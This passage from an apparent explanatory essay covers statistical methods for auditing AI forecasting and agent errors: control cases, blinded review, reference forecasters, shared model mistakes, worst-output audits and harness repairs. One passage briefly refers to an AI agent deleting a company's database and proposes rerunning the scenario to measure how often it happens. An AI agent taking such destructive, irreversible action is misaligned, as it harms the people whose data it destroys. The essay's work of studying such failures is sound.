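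Reviewers find serious flaws in 25% of the control cases, where the work ended well. Some of those flaws are false alarms, and others are real mistakes that did no harm. Without the 25% figure, the company might conclude that flaws explain 35% of its failures, when reviewers would have found many of those flaws even if the work had ended well.

The remaining difference, between 35% and 25%, suggests how much the flaws contributed. Take 100 failures, of which 65 had no serious flaw. Among the control cases, there are three sound decisions for every flawed one. If flaws made no difference to the outcome, 65 sound failures would come with about 22 flawed ones. The audit found 35, so roughly 13 of every 100 failures happened because of a flaw:

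(0.35 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.13

This assumes that the control cases are typical of the agent's decisions and that flaws aren't more common in hard cases, which would fail more often anyway. Random mistakes by reviewers shrink the measured difference between the groups, so the true figure may be higher. The sample also has to be large. With 500 cases in each group, the 95% interval for the ten-point difference runs from about 4 to 16 points, but with 100 in each it runs from −3 to 23, and the company couldn't tell whether flaws had mattered.

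The calculation doesn't show which 13 failures the flaws caused. It also isn't a reason to excuse the other flawed decisions, since an agent can act carelessly in a case that would have gone wrong anyway.

Control cases can show that poor care also occurs when patients survive. In *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care*, Vollam, Gustafson and colleagues (2021) reviewed patients who had moved from intensive care to an ordinary ward. They judged overall care poor or very poor for 62 of the 250 who died (25%) and 8 of the 20 who survived (40%). The survivors were too few and not randomly sampled, so this doesn't show that they had worse care. But a reviewer who had read only the files of patients who died could easily have blamed poor care for more of the deaths than one who had also read the survivors' files.

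### Objections to blinding

If auditors see only cases that went wrong, they can guess the outcome, and the main remedy is to include control cases. Gordon and colleagues went further by hiding old films in the day's work, and found this practical at low volumes. It should be easier with a model auditor, which can check thousands of routine runs with a few failures mixed in.

A company can also test the blinding by asking reviewers, after their verdicts, to guess how each case ended and explain why. Reviewers who point to a serious flaw in the decision may be good judges, but the blinding has failed if they mention a log that stops abruptly or the name of a well-known customer.

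Blinding can also hide facts that reviewers need. Vollam and colleagues say it isn't realistic to hide a patient's likely outcome without removing key information. They were asking whether better care would have prevented the death, and nobody can answer that without knowing how the patient died. Similarly, reviewers of a deleted database can't say which safeguard would have prevented the loss until they know which command caused it.

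Two-stage review deals with this by having blinded reviewers judge whether the agent acted reasonably on the information it had. Informed reviewers then check whether the flaw they found caused the harm. The second check is needed because a blinded reviewer can fault a failed case for a reason unrelated to the failure. When the Stockholm films were mixed, two of the three reviewers marked the wrong place on the interval cancer films almost as often as the right one.

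Some forensic examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate, so hiding it does harm. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply, which uses a mathematical model of the examiner's decision. If irrelevant context leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. Context can also be counted twice, as when a jury hears about a confession and then about a fingerprint match that the confession helped to produce. A company makes the same mistake when it treats the size of a loss as evidence of carelessness and then cites an auditor whose verdict already reflects that loss.

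The most serious objection is that blinded reviewers may miss real faults. They have less reason to look hard at any one case, and they may overlook the same things as the people who built the system. The Norwegian study recommends both blinded and informed reviews, because radiologists can learn from signs they notice only in hindsight. A company that wants to repair a system should also use both, since a fault is worth fixing whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

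A miss by blinded reviewers is evidence when deciding blame. If several competent people study the record with the time and tools that the original team had, and none of them sees the problem, it probably wasn't obvious. This argument works only if the reviewers are able to find real faults. The Norwegian mix made it possible to check this because it included cancers that screeners had caught, and an AI audit could include runs with known, visible errors. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of those but pass the failed run, that is some evidence in the agent's favor, but it is little evidence if they catch only three.

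## Would another competent forecaster or model have avoided the error?

An auditor can compare what the system did with what a reference agent did, or would have done, with the same information at the same time. The reference agent can be an expert, a crowd, a market, another model or a simple rule. Courts do something similar with an imagined "reasonable person", and some regulators with a careful human driver.

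### Why one better answer proves little

Suppose an AI forecaster gave a satellite launch a 90% chance of happening on schedule and a reference agent gave it 70%. The launch slipped, so the AI's squared error was 0.81 and the reference agent's was 0.49. It seems a competent forecaster would have avoided much of the error.

Whether that's true depends on q, the best probability obtainable at the time. Call the system's forecast p and the reference agent's forecast r. Both face the same event, so the error due to chance cancels out of the difference between their expected scores, which leaves

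expected difference = (p − q)² − (r − q)²

If q was 0.9, the difference is 0 − 0.04 = −0.04, so the system should beat the reference agent by 0.04 per question on average. In 90% of cases, the launch goes ahead and the system does better by 0.08. In the other 10%, which are the cases an auditor sees, the launch doesn't go ahead and the system does worse by 0.32.

It takes many questions to find out who is better. The difference between the two scores has only two possible values, which are 0.4 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.12. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.12/√n. With 36 questions, the expected advantage of 0.04 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the measured advantage will fall below the threshold about half the time.

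When the system's forecast is the right one, the general formula is

n = 16q(1 − q) / (p − r)²

The auditor would need 144 questions if the reference agent had said 80% instead of 70%, and 576 if it had said 85%. The questions also have to be independent. If one hurricane delays 36 launches, the auditor learns little more from all of them than from a single delayed launch.

Comparing both forecasters on the same questions requires far fewer questions, because chance outcomes affect both. If the system and the reference agent in the example answered separate sets of similar questions, each would need 180 questions instead of 36.

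Real contests are often too short to rank forecasters reliably. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with added noise beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. In *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), six models predicted all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, but it did so in only 54% of repeated resamplings of the matches.

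A reference agent therefore has to be judged on many questions other than the disputed one. If it has a strong record on those, its forecast in the disputed case is an estimate of q, whichever way the case turned out. If such a forecaster said 70% before the launch, the auditor can put the system's avoidable error at about (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. That is an eighth of the 0.32 by which the system's score on this launch was worse than the forecaster's. The estimate is rough, since even a good forecaster may have been wrong about this launch.

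### Simple rules and repeat runs

The least demanding comparison is with a forecaster who uses only the base rate, such as the share of similar launches that left on time. Doing better than that shows only basic competence. Anyone could have used the base rate, so a system that does worse over many questions is making avoidable errors.

A slightly better rule can be much harder to beat. In the World Cup test, the six models were right in 63.9% of matches on average. Always naming the most common type of result would have been right in 45.2%, but always backing the bookmaker's favourite was right in 64.4%. The models' average was no higher than that, even though they had web search and a long dossier on each team.

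With an AI system, the auditor can also rerun the same model on the frozen inputs. If the original launch forecast was 90% but twenty new runs average 75%, the error was partly due to chance, and the developer could have reduced such errors by averaging several runs. If all twenty runs give about 90%, the cause lies in the model, its instructions or its evidence.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity that shows how much averaging can help. If pᵢ are the separate forecasts, p̄ is their average and y is the result (1 or 0), then

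(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term measures how much the forecasts differ. Forecasts of 90%, 80% and 70% for the failed launch have an average score of 0.647, while their mean, 80%, scores 0.640, so averaging lowers the score by only 0.007. With forecasts of 90%, 60% and 30%, it would lower the score by 0.06. Aitchison and colleagues argue that repeat runs of one model are usually more like the first set, so averaging them helps little.

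Repeat runs also work for actions. An auditor of the PocketOS incident could rebuild the agent's situation in a test environment and count how often it deletes the database. If the agent deletes it in 15 of 20 runs, the developer could have found the fault with a few tests. If it never does in 20 runs, that would suggest a rarer failure, though the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The auditor can then put other agents in the same situation.

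### Other models and their shared mistakes

If another model from the same period handles the case correctly every time, choosing that model would probably have avoided the error. Cases where all the models fail are harder to interpret, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

The clearest evidence comes from questions with a fixed right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got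 wrong.

Shared errors are harder to measure in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. Spiro concludes that the three work like a single forecaster with some noise. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the result, and the result depends partly on chance. Two forecasters who always gave the true probability would have identical errors, with a correlation of 1.

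The forecasting community on the website Metaculus scored 0.084 on the same questions, and the models scored between 0.16 and 0.18. If about half of each model's error was chance, two models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if their own mistakes were unrelated. The correlation of 0.77 therefore suggests shared mistakes, but fewer than it first appears to.

Newer models also tend to make the same forecasts. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four AI agents forecast the same 104 matches, and all four favoured the same result in 92% of them. When they agreed, they were right about twice as often as they were wrong, so all four were wrong on roughly 30 of the same matches. An auditor who treated those errors as independent would greatly overestimate the evidence that nobody could have foreseen the results.

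A comparison with another model is more informative when that model thinks differently. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that duplicates the others. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale, where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so the order of these contributions is more reliable than their size.

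When every model makes the same error, choosing a different model wouldn't have helped, but the error may still have been foreseeable. A mistake that all current models make is easy to find by testing, so a developer may have had more reason to expect it than a rare mistake.

### Experts, crowds and markets in 2026

Until recently, an auditor who wanted the strongest reference agent would have asked expert human forecasters. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of its Pro Forecasters, people with strong records, answers the same questions as a team of the best AI forecasting bots. It hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores, where 0 would mean that the teams did equally well:

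| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot. On the spring tournament's 99 shared questions, Metaculus found that the Pros scored better on 64%, but that many of the bots' wins were larger. Counting wins can therefore mislead an auditor. In the launch example, the better forecaster wins nine questions out of ten and loses heavily on the tenth, but the worse forecaster could just as easily have that record.

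ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In late 2025, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

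This comparison is weaker evidence than the Metaculus one. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the newest AI systems answered different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

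AI systems have also done well in open competitions. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares results like these to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is equal to the best human forecasters.

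A crowd is a good reference agent only if its members forecast well. In the summer tournament, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored about −2. A small group of proven forecasters seems to be a better reference than all the participants together.

A market price is dated and publicly recorded, and it is hard to beat. The betting odds had a better Brier score (0.469, on a scale from 0 to 2) than all four of Ding, Guo and Xu's agents (0.471 to 0.483). The agents' probabilities followed the odds closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Three of the four agents lost between 12% and 24% of what they staked on bets against the market's favourite. The fourth, Grok, made a profit but placed only five such bets.

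An auditor learns little from a forecast close to the market price if the system had seen that price. A large departure from the price is more informative. If the system had no special information and has a record of losing when it departs from the market, its error was probably avoidable. Prices are less useful in thin markets. A trader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that if the highest buyer offers 20% and the lowest seller asks 80%, nobody can say what the market's probability is.

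On questions that resolve within a few months, an auditor in 2026 can use a team of experts, a team of the best bots or a busy market as the reference agent. There is little evidence that any is clearly better than the others. The choice must fit the date of the mistake. The best bots were still far behind the Pros in the second quarter of 2025, so a bot from 2026 is not a fair reference agent for a forecast made then.

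### How much error could anyone have removed?

A reference agent's average score gives a rough upper limit on the error due to chance, because every forecaster's expected score includes all of that error. The best forecaster's score gives the lowest limit. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, Dominus (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 market questions where the market scored 0.100. By that measure, at least 0.017 of the market's error was avoidable, though with so few questions the 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.035.

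The scores don't set a lower limit on error, because someone may always find a better method. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and others of predictions about sports and box-office takings. The typical error of prediction markets was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sports, and 6% smaller for films. Reeves argues that most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

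Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues work hard to keep matches even, so any improvement will look small. In sports, the markets' gain over the simple model was still half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. World events also seem more predictable than sports. Metaculus's Pros beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the sports markets beat such a forecaster by only 0.04.

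The post then gives a rough estimate of how good an ideal forecaster could be, based on three analogies: the gain from simple models to markets, from professional forecasters to the strongest known team, and from human to computer chess. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the ideal forecaster would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the analogy.

Those figures imply a limit on the Brier score. If the ideal forecaster is calibrated and such events happen half the time, its expected score is (1 − m)/2, where m is the average probability it gives to events that do happen. The market's score is 0.25, and the ideal forecaster's would be 0.23, 0.22 or 0.19, depending on the analogy. Even under the most optimistic analogy, about three quarters of the market's error is chance. The post describes its numbers as partly "napkin math", so they give only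 a plausible range. But an auditor who calls most of the error on such a question avoidable is assuming more skill than anyone has shown.

### Unfair comparisons

An auditor who picks the reference agent after seeing who was right can make almost any error look avoidable. In the Colombian test, the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4%, but nobody could have known in advance which model to trust on which question. Likewise, if each of 15 forecasters has an independent 10% chance of betting against the launch for a poor reason, there is a 79% chance that at least one will.

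Good Judgment gives the example of an American interest-rate cut in September 2025. Its superforecasters held at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. A market forecast of 92% would have earned a Brier score of 0.0064, against 0 for the superforecasters. But whoever chose this example already knew that the cut had happened. Good Judgment also says that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions, and that record, if complete, would be much better evidence than one success. To avoid choosing with hindsight, the auditor should select the reference agent by its record up to the day of the forecast, before looking at its forecast in the disputed case.

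A reference agent may also have had later information. ForecastBench shows its entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus found that the price on the due date was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the older price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the due-date price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price entrants were shown, but that was the older price. The result holds up fairly well against the older price, since 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying it.

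A newer model can have a similar advantage even if it doesn't know the outcome. FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters, notes that a model trained closer to the date of a question is more familiar with the news of the period, so it can search more effectively. When an auditor replays an old case with a newer model, the model may go straight to the faulty valve for this reason.

The comparison should also account for time and effort. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that ForecastBench compared one model with the median of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A group that spent days on a question is too strict a standard for an assistant that had a minute. But a human expert can be too lenient a standard, because De Neufville says a language model can do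 research in half an hour that would take him a week. If an expert missed a fact for lack of time, that doesn't excuse an AI system that could have read every relevant page.

The most demanding comparison is with the best action in hindsight. For forecasts, this means a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is always right. That forecaster scores 0, so the comparison counts all of the system's error as avoidable, including the part due to chance. This mistake is harder to notice when judging actions. Take the agent from the earlier experiment on luck, whose two tools worked 84% and 60% of the time, and suppose that the tools fail independently. In 0.16 × 0.60, or about 10% of runs, the better tool fails when the worse one would have worked. An auditor who reviews those runs one at a time will find that the agent chose wrongly each time, yet switching to the worse tool for every run would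 raise the failure rate from 16% to 40%.

In Wang and colleagues' World Cup results, each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, while 27 matches ended in a draw. This shortfall could also be mistaken for a flaw in the models. The betting odds in Ding, Guo and Xu's data gave a draw an average chance of about 23%, and a forecaster who has to name one result should seldom name one that unlikely. To show that the missing draws were avoidable, an auditor would need a rule that identified them before kick-off without making more predictions wrong than it corrected.

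## What goes wrong when only the worst outputs are audited?

Suppose an AI system forecasts 1,000 events and gives each a 95% probability, which is the best estimate anyone could have made. About 50 of the events won't happen. Each of those 50 forecasts gets a Brier score of 0.9025, though none was a mistake.

Now add 50 flawed forecasts. The system says 95% for these as well, but it has overlooked something, and the best obtainable probability was 60%. About 20 of these events don't happen. An auditor who asks for the worst scores gets a list of about 70 forecasts, all with the same score:

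| | Event didn't happen (on the worst list) | Event happened (not on the list) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flawed forecasts | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 980 | 1,050 |

An auditor who expects every miss to have a cause will look for 50 causes that don't exist, and with hindsight will probably believe they have found some. The list of misses also leaves out 30 of the 50 flawed forecasts, because those events happened anyway.

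The list is still a good place to look for flaws, since 29% of its entries are flawed, compared with under 5% of all the forecasts. But it is a poor guide to what the developer should change. Lowering every forecast from 95% to 60% would improve the average score on the list from 0.9025 to 0.36, but it would worsen the average over all 1,050 forecasts from 0.063 to 0.173.

### Forecasters judged by disasters

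In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger part that nobody could know. A perfect forecaster predicted the knowable part exactly. An "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast, which is a large error when most outcomes lie between −2 and 2.

Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster had an average squared error of 0.67 and the extremist had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster had 2.12 and the extremist had 1.61, so anyone who checked only those cases would have judged the extremist the better forecaster.

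The perfect forecasts look too low in those cases because luck usually contributes a lot to an extreme outcome. In this simulation, when the outcome is 3, the perfect forecast averages only 1. The forecasts are still unbiased, because when the perfect forecast is 1, the outcome averages 1. The apparent bias comes from sorting the cases by outcome. Lerch and colleagues advise sorting by forecast instead, which amounts to checking calibration, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the same advice.

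Sorting by outcome also gives forecasters a bad incentive. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster who always predicts disaster is never faulted for false alarms. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. An appeals court later cleared the scientists.

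### The hundred worst merger forecasts

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, audited the worst outputs of their AI system, which predicts whether an announced company takeover will go through. Twelve research agents collect information from company filings and other dated sources, and a version of GPT-4o trained on past deals turns it into a probability. On 404 deals from 2025, the system did better than market prices and newer general-purpose models on the study's main scores.

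The researchers then took the 100 forecasts with the largest squared errors and had GPT-5 assign each one a main cause:

| Main cause | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| A relevant fact was missing from the prompt, out of date or wrong | 60 |
| The fact was in the prompt, but the model gave it too little weight | 20 |
| The model saw the right risks but gave the wrong probability | 17 |
| An outside shock that nobody could plausibly have anticipated | 3 |
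| The model invented a fact | 0 |

Jajal and colleagues conclude that most of the largest errors came from missing information rather than faulty reasoning. The table can't show how many of the 100 errors were avoidable, or even that missing information made the forecasts worse.

The biggest gap is that GPT-5 didn't examine any forecasts that turned out well. If 60% of those also lacked a relevant fact, the first row wouldn't help explain why forecasts fail. Another part of the study suggests omissions were common across all the forecasts. For each deal, GPT-5 wrote a checklist of less obvious risks and reassuring facts that people could have found around the day of the announcement. The system's reports covered only 50.2% of the checklist on average, although about 84% of the deals closed. Some of the uncovered items may have been in the prompt without reaching the report, and many probably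 mattered less than the facts in the error analysis. But an auditor who looks for a missing fact in any of these forecasts has a good chance of finding one.

GPT-5 also wasn't blinded to the outcomes, since the list contained only bad misses. None of the five causes covers ordinary bad luck. Suppose the system correctly gave a deal a 90% chance of closing, but the deal collapsed after a dispute that everyone knew was possible. That isn't an outside shock, so GPT-5 would have to classify it as a missing fact, a neglected fact or a wrong probability. Even a faultless system that gave a 90% probability for every forecast in the test would have about 111 misses, enough to fill the list.

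Some of the "worst" forecasts were not very wrong. In one example, the system gave a 45% chance to a merger that went through, for a squared error of 0.30. Events given a 45% chance should happen almost half the time, so the outcome alone doesn't show a mistake. The evidence of a mistake is that both groups of shareholders had already approved the merger and the prompt left that out.

The 100 forecasts may also represent far fewer separate mistakes. The test had 1,115 forecasts for 404 deals because the system forecast most deals on several dates. If it missed a large shareholder's opposition in March, it could easily have missed it again in May and July, and that one mistake would appear in the table as three errors.

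Finally, the researchers had switched off web search to keep later information out of the test. They say search would have reduced the number of missing facts. Many of the 60 cases may therefore reflect the experiment's design rather than a fault the system would have in normal use.

### What the merger audit does establish

Some of the findings are valid without control cases, because an auditor can check them against dated documents. In one case, the prompt described a bid that had lapsed in 2019 and left out the live offer from 2025, which was a fault whether or not the deal closed. In another, the system gave an offer an 81% chance, but the prompt left out a hostile shareholder's stake of more than 30% in the company. An auditor can confirm that omission and that the stake was public that day.

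Adding a missing fact might not have reversed the forecast. Jajal and colleagues describe their examples as cases where one missing fact would have reversed the conclusion. They also tested the effect of new facts by editing the information on a single deal that the system had put at 82%. Opposition from a major shareholder lowered the forecast to 54%, but a recommendation against the deal from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, lowered it only to 73%. One of the 60 cases is a 65% forecast that lacked negative recommendations from ISS and a similar firm. The same nine-point drop would have left it at 56%. Deals differ, so checking a case requires adding the missing fact to the original prompt and running the forecast again.

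The audit of the worst outputs found no invented facts, and a separate check that looked beyond those outputs supports this finding. It found that only 0.1% of the claims in the system's reports were unsupported, or about one claim in every 30 reports.

The study's main score has a milder version of the problem with worst lists. It is a Brier score that gives failed and successful deals equal total weight, even though successes are much more common. If 84% of deals close, each failure counts 5.25 times as much as a success. A forecaster who correctly puts a deal at 95% would then get the best expected score by saying

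0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 5.25) ≈ 78%

The researchers did this because a collapsed deal can cost an investor far more than a completed one earns. They also repeated failed deals in the training data, which improved this score. Both choices favour a more pessimistic forecaster. They print eleven of the 60 cases, and in five of those the deal went through after the system had given it a less than 50% chance. Some of those errors may come partly from the training, which a search for missing facts wouldn't reveal.

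### Explanations from a single wrong answer

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) has a similar problem with individual examples. Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 forecasting questions, with and without recent news, and described three ways the news misled models. They illustrated each with a question that a model got right without news and wrong with it.

One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. The model gave a 34% chance without news and 54% after reading headlines about record highs. The index fell short. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias and the second forecast overconfident. But 54% is close to a coin toss, and the same forecast would have looked good if the index had risen a little further.

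But in the full results, adding news raised the share of right answers on the 25 finance questions for all four models, with GPT-4.1 going from 40% to 68%. A developer who read only the S&P example might remove recent headlines and make the finance forecasts worse. In entertainment, news lowered the accuracy of three of the four models, so the developer would have better reason to remove it there.

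Another of their examples is convincing by itself. The model was asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. When given news, it took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show, which was a mistake however the question resolved. An auditor can test any entry on a list of worst outputs by asking whether it would still look like a fault if the event had gone the other way.

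### Why useless fixes seem to work

Suppose the developer of the 95% forecaster studies the 70 misses, adds an ineffective line to the prompt, and tries the system on 70 new questions of the same kinds. The system will miss 2 or 3 of the 50 questions like those with sound forecasts and about 8 of the 20 like those with flawed forecasts. Misses fall from 70 to 10 or 11, the average score improves from 0.90 to 0.14, and the developer concludes that the new line works.

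A group picked for its extreme results will usually have less extreme results next time, because the luck that helped put it in the group doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The same thing happens when a developer reruns an agent's failed tasks. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, it will fail about 30 tasks out of 100, then pass about 21 of those 30 on a second try without any changes to the agent.

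The remedy is to run the old version on the same new questions. If it also misses 10 or 11, the fix did nothing. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for a coding agent's harness, meaning the tools, instructions and automatic checks around the model. Before accepting a change, the method runs the old and new harness on the same tasks with the same model. It keeps the change if the share of runs that succeed or the share that are useful for further training improves, and neither gets worse.

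This rule doesn't test for statistical significance, so a useless change can pass by luck. If the two rates moved independently, a change that did nothing would pass about one time in four, and at least one of five such changes would pass 76% of the time. Removing all the accepted changes lowered the final agent's success rate on new tasks by up to 7.7 percentage points, so some of them clearly helped.

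Repeated failures are better evidence than single ones. In the forecasting example, flawed forecasts accounted for 29% of the entries on the first worst list, but about 76% (8 out of 10.5) of the kinds of question that failed again on the second try. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system that diagnoses and repairs an agent's harness from its failed runs. Because a single failure can be accidental, the researchers have HarnessFix merge diagnoses that point to the same flaw before it changes anything. It then tests each repair on separate tasks, including ones that the old harness had solved.

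With GPT-5 mini, the repairs raised success rates by 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points on four benchmarks. The researchers measured this on randomly chosen tasks that weren't used in the repairs, so regression to the mean can't explain the gains. Without the test on separate tasks, the gains were 2.0 to 6.1 points smaller.

*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its system pools the causes it finds in failed runs, and accepts a repair only if the targeted failure becomes less common and other behaviour doesn't get worse. It can also attribute a failure to the model rather than the harness, but like the merger study, it has no category for bad luck.

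### Sampling the successes

An auditor can learn how common a flaw is by reviewing some outputs that turned out well. A random sample is the simplest way to do this, but it takes a lot of reading. In the forecasting example, an auditor would have to read 21 random forecasts on average to find each flawed one, compared with 3.5 from the worst list.

Combining the two is cheaper. Suppose the auditor reads all 70 misses and a random 98 of the 980 successes. The misses contain 20 flawed forecasts and the sample of successes should contain about 3. Each success in the sample stands for ten, so the estimated total is

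20 + 3 × 10 = 50

The auditor now estimates that about 50 forecasts were flawed and that 40% of those missed, compared with only 5% of the sound ones. The estimate is rough because the sample of 98 successes contained only 3 flawed forecasts. The 95% interval for the number of flawed forecasts among all 980 successes is about 6 to 85.

Matched control cases serve a different purpose, which is to test whether a suspected cause really goes with failure. For each bad merger forecast, an auditor could find a good one with the same stated probability, made at a similar stage of a similar deal, and have blinded reviewers look for missing facts in both. Suppose they find one in 60 of 100 bad forecasts and in 50 of 100 good ones. The odds ratio is

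(60 × 50) / (40 × 50) = 1.5

so missing facts have only a weak link with failure. If the reviewers find missing facts in just 10 of the good forecasts, the ratio is (60 × 90) / (40 × 10) = 13.5, and the researchers' explanation looks much stronger. The odds ratio suits this design because it doesn't depend on how many successes the auditor chooses to review for each failure.

### Testing all the outputs at once

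A calibration test can show that something is wrong before anyone reads a single forecast. If all 1,050 forecasts of 95% were right, the auditor should expect 52.5 misses, with a standard deviation of

√(1,050 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7.1

Seventy misses is about 2.5 standard deviations too many, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time.

When the stated probabilities vary, the auditor can simulate the worst list that a faultless system would produce. There are four steps:

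1. Treat every stated probability as correct, and let a computer draw a random result for each forecast.
2. Score the forecasts against those results and make a list of the worst ones.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Compare the real worst list with the simulated ones.

For the 95% forecaster, nearly all the simulated lists would have between 39 and 67 misses. The real list has 70, which is 17.5 more than the simulated average, so bad luck alone would produce about three quarters of the list. Jajal and colleagues could run the same simulation on their 1,115 forecasts, using one random draw per deal so that forecasts for the same deal share a result.

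Both tests check only calibration, so a system that ignores useful evidence can still pass them, and neither test shows which forecasts were flawed.

To find flawed forecasts, the auditor can select by something visible before the outcome, such as reliance on one source or a large departure from the market price. Suppose the 50 flawed forecasts are the ones where the system had found only a single article. The auditor reviews all 50 and finds 20 misses, where forecasts that are right 95% of the time would produce 2 or 3. This is overwhelming evidence of a flaw, and the review also includes the 30 flawed forecasts that succeeded. The auditor should choose the features before seeing the results, or confirm them on later forecasts. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold should expect one of them to appear linked to misses by chance.

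### Successful agents make mistakes too

An auditor who reads only an AI agent's failed runs might think something predicts failure when it is just as common in successful ones. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents from 2025 and later. Visible signs of an error, such as error messages, appeared in 72% of the failed runs and 74% of the successful ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error.

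Successful and failed runs differed more in how the agents responded to signs of error. Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs. This makes ignoring a sign a more plausible explanation for failure than the presence of one, although the comparison isn't quite fair. For failed runs, Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before the point after which the agent never recovered. Half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12, while the first visible sign typically came at about step 16, so many of the failed agents may have had nothing to respond to in time.

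The study's annotators also judged that in 57.9% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed and ignored, forgot or misread it. They didn't sort the errors in successful runs this way, so nobody can tell whether this kind of error is more common when agents fail.

Controls also have to match the failures on the right things, such as task difficulty. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents it tested on the same 500 software repairs. This pattern suggests that agents fail when they wander, but it could also arise because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often.

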